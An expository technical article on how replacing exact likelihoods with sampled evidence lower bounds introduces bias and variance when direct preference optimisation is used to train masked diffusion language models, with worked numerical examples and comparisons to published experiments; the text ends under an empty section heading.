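# Bias and variance in direct preference optimisation when the likelihood is only approximated

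## Preference training and models whose likelihood cannot be computed

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on human judgements. It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and its loss depends on the probability the model assigns to each. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO to replace a longer procedure, in which developers first trained a separate reward model on the judgements and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward.

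Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs the exact log-likelihood of each response, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. Models that write from left to right compute this number as they generate text, but diffusion models, which start from noise or a row of blanks and refine the text over several passes, do not. Developers who apply DPO to diffusion models therefore replace the log-likelihood with a computable lower bound, which they estimate from a few random samples. This introduces two errors: the bound is below the true value by an amount that more sampling cannot reduce, and the sampling adds noise.

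*LLaDA2.0* (2025) reports on a family of diffusion language models with up to 100 billion parameters. It describes DPO on 1.5 million preference pairs, using the lower bound in place of the likelihood.

### From a preference pair to a loss

*LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints two of the preference pairs used to train its 8-billion-parameter diffusion model. In one, the prompt asks the model to choose among three statements about its own intelligence and to answer entirely in capitals. The preferred response gives the chosen statement in capitals, while the rejected response gives the same statement in ordinary letters, with its list number in front.

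To turn such a pair into a training signal, DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. It assumes that every response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

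Here *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred response and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 is chosen 88% of the time.

The rewards are unknown, and DPO avoids fitting them separately. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective that reinforcement learning would pursue. The model in training, called the policy, should earn a high expected reward, but it pays a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy called the reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy that solves this problem has a known form:

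$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The normalising constant *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response, which makes the formula useless for direct calculation. Solving it for the reward gives β log(π*/π<sub>ref</sub>) + β log *Z*(*x*), and the troublesome term now depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so *Z* cancels. What remains, with the policy π<sub>θ</sub> in place of the optimum, is the DPO loss for one pair:

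$$\ell_{\text{exact}} = -\log \sigma(s^*), \qquad s^* = \beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here Δ(*y*) is the log-likelihood of response *y* under the policy minus its log-likelihood under the reference model. The formula omits the prompt *x*, which is the same throughout.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the preferred response has a log-likelihood of −12.0 under the policy and −14.0 under the reference model, and the rejected response has −9.5 and −9.0. Relative to the reference, the policy's log-likelihood is 2.0 higher for the preferred response and 0.5 lower for the rejected one, a difference of 2.5. With β = 0.2, the value that Zhu and colleagues used, *s*\* is 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.474. At the start of training the policy and the reference are identical, so *s*\*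 is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The loss is lower in this example even though the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher likelihood than the preferred one, because the loss depends only on how the policy's log-likelihoods differ from the reference model's.

### Why a masked diffusion model cannot supply the four numbers

An autoregressive model, the usual kind of language model, predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The likelihood of a response is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, by the chain rule of probability. One pass of the network over the finished text computes all these probabilities, and their logarithms add up to the exact log-likelihood.

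Most open-source diffusion language models are based on masked diffusion, according to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026). The forward process takes a noise level *t* between 0 and 1 and independently replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability *t*, so the text is intact at *t* = 0 and fully masked at *t* = 1. A network learns to reverse this process by reading the partly masked text and outputting a probability distribution over the vocabulary for each masked position. To generate text, the model starts with only masks and fills them in over several steps, in no fixed order.

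The same response can therefore arise along many paths, and its probability is the sum over all of them. Suppose a response has two tokens, and with both masked the network gives the correct first token probability 0.5 and the correct second token 0.2. The second gets 0.8 once the first is visible, and the first gets 0.6 once the second is visible. Filling in from the left produces the response with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and filling in from the right with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Different orders generally give different probabilities, as Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024) point out in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*, although consistent predictions would give the same product in either order. If the model picks its order at random, the true probability is the mean of the two, 0.26, and the log-likelihood is −1.35.

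The exact likelihood is easy to compute for two tokens, but a response of 20 tokens can be filled in about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders. Many orders pass through the same partly filled text, so a calculation can reuse work between them. It still needs one run of the network for every possible set of visible tokens, which is about a million runs for 20 tokens and about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for calling the exact value intractable: the likelihood does not factorise, and the sum runs over all trajectories.

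The "exact" likelihood is that of a model that unmasks tokens one at a time in random order, but deployed models rarely generate like that. Kuleshov and colleagues report that open-source diffusion models all use decoding rules based on the network's confidence, for instance committing first to the tokens the network is most confident about. Even a perfect calculation would therefore describe an idealised sampler, and the real sampler may give a response a different probability.

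### The evidence lower bound

The computable substitute is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. In the two-token case, the true log-likelihood is the logarithm of an average, log[(0.40 + 0.12)/2]. The ELBO is the average of the logarithms, (log 0.40 + log 0.12)/2, which is −1.52. Because the logarithm is concave, the ELBO never exceeds the true log-likelihood. *DiPOD* (2026) describes the general step in the same way, with the bound moving the logarithm inside the expectation and leaving a weighted sum of predictions for masked tokens. The difference between the true log-likelihood and the ELBO, here 0.17, is the bound gap, and its size in real models is disputed.

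An average of logarithms is something that random sampling can estimate. Suppose that *l* of the *L* tokens in a response are still masked at some point in a random order. Each of the *l* is equally likely to come next, so the expected log-probability of the next token is the sum over all masked tokens divided by *l*. A complete order passes through every value of *l* from *L* down to 1. Picking one value at random and multiplying by *L* therefore gives the right total on average:

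$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{l \sim U\{1,\dots,L\}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_l}\left[\frac{L}{l} \sum_{i\,\text{masked}} \log p_\theta(y^i \mid y_l, x)\right]$$

In this form the process masks exactly *l* tokens, chosen at random. The other common form draws a masking rate *t* and masks each token independently with that probability:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U[0,1]}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_t}\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i\,\text{masked}} \log p_\theta(y^i \mid y_t, x)\right]$$

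Ou and colleagues proved that the 1/*t* form, with its sign reversed, equals the expected negative log-likelihood over all generation orders. The 1/*t* form is also the pre-training objective of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained from scratch in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps this objective for LLaDA's successor. The objective uses a random masking rate. Older masked language models such as BERT learn from a similar fill-in task at a fixed rate, so their training loss does not bound a likelihood.

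The two forms are equal on average, but estimates from the 1/*t* form vary much more. Nie and colleagues found that it needed more than 1,000 random samples to give a stable estimate, while the *L*/*l* form needed only 128. They explain that independent masking often hides more or fewer tokens than the rate *t* implies, and the weight 1/*t* doesn't adjust for the actual number. The formula also implies that a single sample of the 1/*t* form has infinite variance unless the network predicts lone masked tokens with certainty. When *t* is small, the chance of masking exactly one token is roughly *Lt* and the squared weight is 1/*t*², so their product grows like *L*/*t*, whose integral down to zero diverges. Cutting off *t* slightly above zero makes the variance finite but shifts the average a little. The *L*/*l* form avoids this problem, and Zhu and colleagues chose it for preference training.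 *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same weight in a reinforcement-learning method.

### Estimating the bound and the preference score

A draw consists of one noise level and one random masking at that level. The estimate of an ELBO is the mean of the bracketed expression over *n* draws, where *n* is the sampling budget. An estimator's bias is the difference between its expected value and the target quantity, and its variance is the expected squared distance between the estimate and its expected value. Averaging over *n* independent draws divides the variance by *n* but does not change this estimator's bias.

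The two-token response shows both. With the *L*/*l* form, a single draw masks only the first token a quarter of the time and returns 2 log 0.6 = −1.02. Another quarter of the time it masks only the second and returns 2 log 0.8 = −0.45. The remaining half of the time it masks both and returns log 0.5 + log 0.2 = −2.30. The mean is −1.52, which equals the ELBO, and the standard deviation is 0.81, falling to 0.29 with eight draws. The estimator is therefore unbiased for the ELBO, but it has a bias of −0.17 for the log-likelihood however many draws are averaged. Two of the three outcomes lie above the true log-likelihood of −1.35, so the lower bound holds on average but is not guaranteed for an individual estimate.

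DPO needs four of these bounds for each pair. Zhu and colleagues combine them into a preference score, which has the shape of *s*\* with ELBOs in place of log-likelihoods:

$$s = \beta\big[B_\theta(y_w) - B_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big] - \beta\big[B_\theta(y_l) - B_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]$$

The estimate ŝ of the score *s* uses the four estimated ELBOs. Since the score is linear in the ELBOs, ŝ is an unbiased estimate of *s*. Each ELBO underestimates the log-likelihood, but because the score subtracts some ELBOs from others, *s* can be higher or lower than *s*\*. If all four bound gaps are equal, they cancel and *s* equals *s*\*. If the policy's gap on the preferred response is smaller than the reference model's, *s* is too high, other things being equal.

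Each pair requires 4*n* evaluations of a large network, which keeps the number of draws small. *LLaDA2.0* reports a single draw per ELBO. Zhu and colleagues used eight in Variance-Reduced Preference Optimization (VRPO), which also includes other measures to reduce noise. Both are far below the 128 draws that Nie and colleagues wanted for a stable likelihood. When the policy and the reference model share the same draws, part of the noise cancels in the subtraction, so this comparison slightly overstates the noise in preference training.

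### Three losses, and what "bias" refers to

Putting the exact score *s*\*, the ELBO score *s* and the estimate ŝ into the same formula gives three different losses. The exact DPO loss is −log σ(*s*\*), which nobody can compute for a diffusion model of useful size. The ELBO-based loss is −log σ(*s*), the value that unlimited sampling would reach. The plug-in loss is −log σ(ŝ), the value that a training run computes. It changes with every set of draws, so the comparison with the other two losses uses its expected value.

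The expected plug-in loss differs from the ELBO-based loss even though ŝ is unbiased for *s*. The curve −log σ bends upwards, so a score that falls too low raises the loss by more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. This difference is the nonlinearity bias. The whole discrepancy then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log\sigma(\hat s)] - \ell_{\text{exact}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log\sigma(\hat s)] + \log\sigma(s)}_{\text{nonlinearity bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log\sigma(s^*) - \log\sigma(s)}_{\text{effect of the bound gaps}}$$

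For the earlier pair, whose exact score is 0.5, suppose the ELBOs of the preferred response are −13.0 under the policy and −15.5 under the reference, and those of the rejected response are −10.3 and −9.3. Each ELBO is 0.3 to 1.5 below its log-likelihood, and together they give a score of 0.7. Suppose also that sampling noise raises or lowers the estimated score by 0.8 with equal probability.

| Loss | Score used | Value |
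|---|---|---|
| Exact DPO loss | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| ELBO-based loss | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| Expected plug-in loss | −0.1 or 1.5, equally likely | 0.473 |

The plug-in loss has a bias of 0.070 relative to the ELBO-based loss but almost none relative to the exact loss, because the two errors cancel in this contrived case. If a larger budget halves the noise to 0.4, the expected plug-in loss drops to 0.421. The bias relative to the ELBO-based loss then falls to 0.018, while the bias relative to the exact loss grows in magnitude to −0.053. A claim that a technique reduces "the bias" is therefore ambiguous unless the target loss is specified.

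Papers disagree about how much bias comes from replacing the likelihood with the ELBO. Zhu and colleagues take the ELBO-based loss as their target and treat the replacement as an approximation with "negligible bias". *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) supports their view and calls the bound empirically tight. However, *GDSD* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for the same class of models, warns that the ELBO surrogate introduces "non-negligible bias" that can make training collapse. A proof that noise around the ELBO-based loss is small cannot settle this disagreement.

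### Labels and batches

Two further sources of error affect DPO with any model, including autoregressive models, whose likelihood can be computed exactly. The first is the labels. Rafailov and colleagues assume that labellers choose at random according to Bradley-Terry probabilities, which already allow for some disagreement. With a true reward difference of 0.5, for example, 38% of labels favour the response with the lower reward. Careless labelling adds mistakes that these probabilities do not account for. Curation can also break the assumption. For LLaDA 1.5, Zhu and colleagues ranked samples with reward models and replaced some preferred responses with text from stronger language models, so the resulting pairs do not come from a labeller's random choices.

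The second source of variance is the choice of pairs. Each training step uses a batch of *m* pairs from a much larger set, and the loss depends on which pairs are drawn. An earlier version of *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separated this effect from the noise in the scores. The variance of the batch loss is the sum of two terms, both divided by *m*. One is the variance between pairs in their expected plug-in loss, and the other is the average variance that sampling the ELBOs adds for a fixed pair. A larger batch shrinks both terms but does not change the nonlinearity bias.

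The first term depends slightly on how one estimates the score, although the authors describe it as independent of this choice. The term contains each pair's expected plug-in loss, which includes that pair's nonlinearity bias, so changing the sampling budget changes the term somewhat. It would reflect the data alone only if the ELBOs were exact.

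## How far the lower bound lies from the true likelihood

The bound gap arises because different generation orders can assign different probabilities to the same response. In each order, the response's probability is a product of conditional probabilities, one per token. The likelihood averages these products over all orders, while the ELBO averages their logarithms. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025) derives the same decomposition for models that tend to mask some positions earlier than others, which gives the orders unequal weights.

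Suppose a response has two possible orders, with products 0.20 and 0.05. Its likelihood is 0.125 and its log-likelihood is −2.08. The ELBO is (log 0.20 + log 0.05)/2, or −2.30, which leaves a gap of 0.22. If both products were 0.125, there would be no gap. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, prove that the ELBO equals the log-likelihood only if every order gives the response the same probability. For *N* equally likely orders with products *p*<sub>σ</sub>, the gap is

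$$g(y) = \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\sigma} p_\sigma\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\sigma}\log p_\sigma \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_\sigma\big[\log p_\sigma\big]$$

The approximation works when the orders differ only moderately. In the example it gives 0.24 instead of 0.22.

The variance in this formula is a property of the network, so a larger sampling budget does not reduce it. To shrink the gap, one has to run several complete orders and average their products before taking the logarithm. With two random orders per estimate, the expected value in the example rises from −2.30 to −2.19, which halves the gap. This takes much more computation, because each complete order needs one network pass per token, whereas an ordinary draw needs one pass in total.

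For a perfectly trained network, the lower bound would equal the true likelihood, because the network's conditional probabilities would all come from one joint distribution and the chain rule would give the same product in every order. The size of the gap therefore depends on how much the product varies between orders in a real network.

### Measured gaps

The cleanest measurement comes from small block diffusion models, which generate blocks of tokens from left to right and use a random order only within each block. A block of four tokens has just 24 possible orders, so *TUBE* (Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues, 2026) could run them all and compute the exact likelihood. It reports perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token (lower is better). On held-out web text, the exact perplexity was 18.46, while the ELBO gave 21.36. The gap in log-likelihood is the natural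 logarithm of their ratio, or 0.15 nats per token.

Blocks of 8 or 16 tokens have too many orders to enumerate, so the authors enclosed the likelihood between two bounds. The lower bound averages the products over many sampled orders before taking the logarithm. The upper bound uses the fact that the logarithm lies below each of its tangents:

$$\log p \;\le\; \log\psi + \frac{p-\psi}{\psi}$$

Here ψ is any positive guess at the likelihood *p*. If *p* is 0.125 and the guess is 0.10, the right-hand side is −2.05, slightly above the true log-likelihood, −2.08. Because *p* enters linearly, a sample average can replace it without adding bias. The three older estimators in the tests apply nonlinear functions to sample averages, which adds bias, and two of them failed on the four-token blocks, giving perplexities of 18.55 and 18.76 when they should have been below the exact 18.46.

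| Block size | Perplexity from the ELBO | True perplexity | Bound gap, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.36 | 18.46 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 22.18 | 18.67 to 19.24 | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| 16 | 22.81 | 18.47 to 19.30 | 0.17 to 0.21 |

The gap seems to grow with block size, but the trend is weak because the ELBO figures for the larger blocks have standard deviations of about 0.6, or 0.03 nats. Turok and colleagues report a lower ELBO perplexity, 20.73, for a four-token model, which would put the gap at 0.12. Their model appears to be the same one, since the autoregressive baseline is identical in both papers.

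A gap of 0.15 nats per token comes to 15 nats over a 100-token response, so the ELBO would understate the probability by a factor of about three million. It is unknown whether that rate applies to a chat model answering a prompt. Ivanov and colleagues explain that their upper bound is hard to use on models without blocks, because the guess ψ has to be close to the probability of the text, which is extremely small for a text of several hundred tokens.

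For LLaDA, the starting point of LLaDA 1.5, the nearest evidence is the exact likelihood that Turok and colleagues computed for a different way of generating text. If a fixed rule chooses which position to reveal next, such as the one where the network is most confident, only one order can produce a given response. The exact log-likelihood is then the sum of the log-probabilities of the true tokens, computed by replaying generation on the finished text and letting the rule choose each position. On three text collections, this method gave LLaDA perplexities 5 to 8% lower than the ELBO did, or 0.05 to 0.08 nats per token.

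That difference combines the bound gap with the effect of switching from random order to confidence order, which can move the likelihood either way. The switch seems to have lowered the likelihood in the four-token block model, where confidence order gave a perplexity of 19.73, worse than the 18.46 that Ivanov and colleagues found for random order. In that model, the ELBO and the confidence-order likelihood differed by only 0.05 nats, although the bound gap was 0.12 to 0.15. LLaDA's bound gap could likewise be larger than 0.08, though this is inferred from much smaller models.

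### When the gaps cancel in the preference score

A large gap does not by itself distort DPO, because the score subtracts ELBOs from one another. Writing each ELBO as a log-likelihood minus its gap gives

$$s - s^* = -\beta\Big\{\big[g_\theta(y_w) - g_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big] - \big[g_\theta(y_l) - g_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]\Big\}$$

Each square bracket is the change in a response's gap since the start of training, when the policy and the reference model were identical. Both brackets therefore start at zero, and the gaps cancel exactly, however large they are. They still cancel exactly if training changes the gaps of the two responses by the same amount.

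Suppose all four gaps start at 15 nats and β is 0.2. If training raises the policy's gap to 18 on both responses, the score is still exact. If it lowers the gap to 13 on the preferred response and raises it to 18 on the rejected one, the score is too high by 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. For the pair in the previous section, whose exact score was 0.5, this error would cut the loss from 0.474 to 0.201 without any corresponding change in the likelihoods.

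No one seems to have measured these changes during preference training, but a related test checks whether the error is the same for different responses to one prompt. When a multiple-choice question is answered by picking the option with the highest likelihood under the model, an error common to all the options does not affect the choice. Turok and colleagues scored LLaDA this way on six tasks. Average accuracy was 54.3% with the ELBO, estimated from 128 draws, compared with 56.8% with the exact likelihood in confidence order and 58.5% in left-to-right order. On one reading-comprehension task, the left-to-right advantage was 9.7 points.

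So the ELBO's error varies between responses, although some of the variation may be sampling noise and some reflects the change of order. The test also lacks a reference model. In DPO, any error that the policy and the reference model share cancels out, and early in training they share nearly all of it.

### Why rejected responses are more exposed

DPO raises the score by increasing the ELBO of the preferred response relative to the reference and decreasing that of the rejected one. The bound gap affects these two operations differently. Take the response with products 0.20 and 0.05, and suppose it is the rejected one. An update moves the products to 0.24 and 0.001:

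| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product in the first order | 0.20 | 0.24 | |
| Product in the second order | 0.05 | 0.001 | |
| Log-likelihood | −2.079 | −2.116 | −0.04 |
| ELBO | −2.303 | −4.167 | −1.86 |

The ELBO drops steeply because one order has become nearly impossible, but the model can still produce the response in the other order, so the response's likelihood has hardly changed. With β = 0.2 and everything else equal, the update raises the ELBO score by 0.37 and the exact score by 0.007. For a pair that started at a loss of 0.693, the loss computed from the ELBO would fall to 0.524, while the exact loss would fall only to 0.689. If the first product had risen to 0.26, the rejected response would have become more likely, but the ELBO would still have fallen by 1.82.

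When the ELBO of a preferred response rises, its log-likelihood can fall by no more than the initial gap between the two, because the gap cannot go below zero. For example, if the products move from 0.20 and 0.05 to 0.11 and 0.11, the ELBO rises by 0.10 while the log-likelihood falls by 0.13, which is within the initial gap of 0.22. On a rejected response the gap can widen without limit, so no fall in the ELBO, however large, guarantees a fall in the likelihood.

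*SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-token response to trace the problem to the gradient. Let *a* be the probability of the correct first token when the second is visible, and *b* its probability when both are masked. The first token contributes (log *a* + log *b*)/2 to the ELBO, with slopes 1/(2*a*) and 1/(2*b*). If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2, the slopes are 0.625 and 2.5, so a step that lowers the ELBO mostly reduces the probability that is already small. For a rejected response, this leaves the probability under the most likely unmasking order mostly unchanged. The larger slope on the smaller probability is useful for a preferred response, because raising the weakest prediction helps every unmasking order that depends on it.

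### The claim that the error is negligible

In their 2025 preprint, Zhu and colleagues state that, in continuous time, the ELBO's bias for a well-trained model "is negligible, as demonstrated in prior works". In the version published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, they say only that prior works suggest the gap "can be small in this setting", although a later passage still uses the phrase "negligible bias". The works they cite there date from 2015 and 2020, before the masked language models in question.

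Neither of the preprint's conditions, continuous time and good training, guarantees that the orders agree. Continuous time ensures that the model reveals one token at a time, which removes the separate error caused by revealing several tokens together. But both orders in the examples above reveal one token at a time, and they still disagree. Good training brings the orders closer together, but the block models were trained for likelihood and still had gaps of 0.12 nats per token or more.

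In both versions, Zhu and colleagues also argue that the symmetry of the DPO loss and the smoothness of the sigmoid soften the error. They are partly right. The slope of −log σ never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so the error in the loss is always smaller than the error in the score, and the symmetry cancels any change in the gap that the two responses share. But DPO pushes the two responses in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect their gaps to change equally. To show that the error is negligible, Zhu and colleagues would need to measure how the gaps change during training, but they rely on earlier work and the shape of the loss.

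### Evidence from reinforcement learning

The experiments that challenge the claim come from reinforcement learning, where the model generates several responses to a prompt and a reward function scores them. The update then raises the log-likelihood of responses that score above the group's average and lowers the log-likelihood of the rest. Wang and colleagues' Sandwiched Policy Gradient (SPG) uses the ELBO for the above-average responses and an upper bound on the log-likelihood for the others, so that progress on its objective implies progress on the true objective.

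The authors fine-tuned LLaDA on two sets of mathematics problems and two kinds of puzzle, and varied only the treatment of below-average responses. The figures are test accuracies in percent, averaged over three response lengths:

| Quantity lowered for below-average responses | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 (competition maths) | Countdown (arithmetic puzzle) | Sudoku (4 × 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
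| None | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Equal mix of the two | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Lowering the ELBO works, and on Countdown it accounts for 21.6 of the 24.4 points between the table's first and last rows. The upper bound adds 0.7 to 3.7 points on three tasks and loses 0.7 on MATH500. The mix does best on every task, but the authors also prove that a suitable mix reduces the variance of the gradient, so its advantage need not come from a better approximation of the likelihood. They also used test accuracy to choose the final checkpoints and a setting of the upper bound, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

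The formula for the upper bound contains a constant that does not depend on the network's parameters. This constant is dropped because it has no effect on the gradient, but without it the formula does not always give an upper bound. Consider a network that gives the correct first token probability 0.5 when both tokens are masked and 0.6 once the second is visible, and gives the correct second token 0.8 when both are masked and 0.2 once the first is visible. The likelihood is (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6)/2 = 0.29. The tightest version of the shortened formula averages each token's two probabilities and multiplies the results, which gives 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275, below the likelihood. This can happen only when the network gives the sequence different probabilities under different unmasking orders, but those are also the only networks for which the lower bound differs from the likelihood.

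Wang and colleagues also tried shifting all rewards so that none was negative, which makes the ELBO a valid bound for every response. Average accuracy on Countdown was then only 25.4% or 31.6%, depending on the algorithm, compared with 67.1% when the method lowered the ELBO of poor responses. The shift also removes the pressure against poor responses, so it changes more than the bound's validity. Still, the result suggests that an imperfect penalty is much better than none.

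*GDSD* offers a broader diagnosis, which it calls training-inference mismatch. Many reinforcement-learning methods weight each response by the ratio of its likelihood under the current policy to its likelihood under the policy that generated it. Using ELBOs in this ratio introduces the bound gap and sampling error. The response also comes from a decoder whose distribution differs from the one the ELBO describes. *GDSD* relies on earlier work for its claims that this mismatch degrades performance and can make training collapse.

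The GDSD experiments compare complete methods and do not isolate the gap between the ELBO and the true likelihood. GDSD avoids the ELBO by training the network's predictions for masked tokens directly towards a target that depends on the reward. With Dream-7B, another diffusion language model, it averaged 83.5% on Countdown, against 66.8% for the best ELBO-based method. Without an additional step that centres the network's outputs, it reached only 67.5%, so nearly all the improvement on that task came from the centring and less than a point came from dropping the ELBO. On Sudoku, the version without centring gained more over the ELBO-based method, scoring 81.3% against 71.8%.

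The asymmetry also applies to DPO, because every preference pair contains a response whose ELBO the loss tries to lower. The size of the effect does not carry over, because SPG has no reference model to cancel the shared part of the gap, whereas DPO starts with complete cancellation. The slope of the DPO loss also shrinks as a pair's score rises, from 0.5 at a score of 0 to 0.05 at a score of 3, so a spurious fall in the rejected ELBO eventually stops the push that caused it. However, DPO may also stop training on a pair whose likelihoods have barely moved.

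The collapse that GDSD describes is the result that carries over least to DPO. A likelihood ratio exponentiates errors in the log-likelihood, so an error of 3 nats multiplies a response's weight by about 20. In DPO with β = 0.2, the same error shifts the score by 0.6 and the loss by less than that. LLaDA 1.5 improved on its predecessor after ELBO-based training, so the gap did not prevent DPO from working there. It is still unknown how much better the model would have done with exact likelihoods.

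### Decoding several tokens per step

The ELBO bounds the likelihood of a model that reveals one token at a time in random order. To save time, deployed models often reveal several tokens per step and draw them independently of one another. This changes the output distribution, even when the network is perfect.

The ELBO is not a lower bound on the log-likelihood of a model that decodes in parallel. Suppose the correct responses are "heads heads" and "tails tails", each with probability 0.5, and the network has learned this exactly. If the model reveals one token at a time, in either order, the first token of "heads heads" has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 1. The ELBO then equals the log-likelihood, −0.69. If the model reveals both tokens at once, it draws each independently, with equal probability of heads or tails. "Heads heads" now has probability 0.25, and half of all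 outputs are mixed pairs that should never occur. The log-likelihood under this sampler is −1.39, which is below the ELBO.

Ivanov and colleagues measured this effect in the four-token block model by limiting the number of steps per block. Revealing one token at a time in random order gave a perplexity of 18.46. Two steps per block gave between 21.55 and 27.40, and a single step gave 97.78. Using two steps therefore raises the negative log-likelihood by at least 0.15 nats per token, about as much as the bound gap in the same model. These figures are for random groups of tokens. The increase should be smaller for decoders that reveal the most confident predictions first, because a nearly certain token depends little on the others in its step.

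The SPG experiments suggest that the mismatch with the decoder can matter more than the choice of bound. During both training and testing, LLaDA generated blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, revealing the two tokens with the highest confidence at each step. Wang and colleagues compared uniformly random masking with masks that imitate this procedure by leaving earlier blocks mostly visible and later blocks fully masked. On Countdown, the imitating masks raised accuracy from 45.4% to 69.3% with the upper bound and from 62.8% to 69.9% with the mix, while replacing the ELBO with the upper bound added 2.2 points. On MATH500, the imitating masks added nothing with the upper bound and only 1.5 points with the mix.

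The mismatch between random masking and block-by-block decoding affects what the model learns from each preference pair in DPO. It also distorts the choice of training data in reinforcement learning, but not in DPO, which does not generate responses during training. Uniformly random masking often hides part of the first block while leaving parts of the last one visible. A decoder that works through the blocks from left to right never processes such a text, so changing the network's predictions for it alters the ELBO and the DPO loss without directly changing the model's output.

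## Where the noise in the preference score comes from and how to reduce it

Each draw uses a random noise level and a random masking, and both make the estimated ELBO vary between sets of draws. They contribute unequally, and a method that reduces the variance from one may not reduce the variance from the other.

### Two sources of noise in one ELBO estimate

Let *Z* be the value that a single draw returns. The law of total variance splits its variance into a part between noise levels and a part within them:

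$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_t\big(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid t]\big)}_{V_t} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid t)\big]}_{V_y}$$

*V*<sub>t</sub> is the variance between levels of the average of *Z* over all maskings at each level. *V*<sub>y</sub> is the variance of *Z* among maskings at the same level, averaged over the levels.

In the two-token response from the first section, half of all draws mask one token and return −1.02 or −0.45, which average −0.73. The other half mask both tokens and always return −2.30. The difference between −0.73 and −2.30 gives *V*<sub>t</sub> = 0.615. The two one-token maskings differ much less, and there is only one way to mask both tokens, so *V*<sub>y</sub> is 0.041. The choice of noise level therefore accounts for 94% of the total variance of 0.656, whose square root is the standard deviation of 0.81 given earlier.

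In *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Rojas, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied the same decomposition to 1,000 samples of web text and also found that most of the variance came from the noise level. This is unsurprising, since a few missing words in an otherwise intact text are easy to guess, while a fully masked text gives the network almost no information.

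Now suppose the estimate uses *n*<sub>t</sub> independent noise levels and *n*<sub>y</sub> independent maskings at each. Averaging the maskings at one level divides *V*<sub>y</sub> by *n*<sub>y</sub> but leaves *V*<sub>t</sub> alone, because all of them share the same level. Averaging over the levels then divides both parts by *n*<sub>t</sub>:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat B) = \frac{V_t}{n_t} + \frac{V_y}{n_t\,n_y}$$

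### How to spend a fixed number of draws

The cost depends on the total number of masked texts, *n* = *n*<sub>t</sub>*n*<sub>y</sub>, since each takes one pass through the network. With *V*<sub>t</sub> = 6, *V*<sub>y</sub> = 2 and a budget of four, there are three ways to split it:

| Noise levels | Maskings per level | *V*<sub>t</sub> term | *V*<sub>y</sub> term | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
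| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

A single draw has a variance of 8. Adding three maskings at the same level reduces this by only 19%, while adding three levels with one masking each reduces it by 75%. The *V*<sub>y</sub> term is the same in every row because it depends only on the total budget. The *V*<sub>t</sub> term shrinks with each new level, so one masking per level is always the best split, or equal best if *V*<sub>t</sub> is zero. Zhu and colleagues prove this and call it optimal allocation. VRPO's three techniques are, in order, a larger budget, optimal allocation and shared draws.

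The preprint of *LLaDA 1.5* overstated the benefit of a larger budget. It gave the variance as order 1/*n* without mentioning the split, but if all the extra draws go to one noise level, the variance in the example cannot fall below 6. The published version corrects the order to 1/*n*<sub>t</sub>.

### Sharing draws between the policy and the reference model

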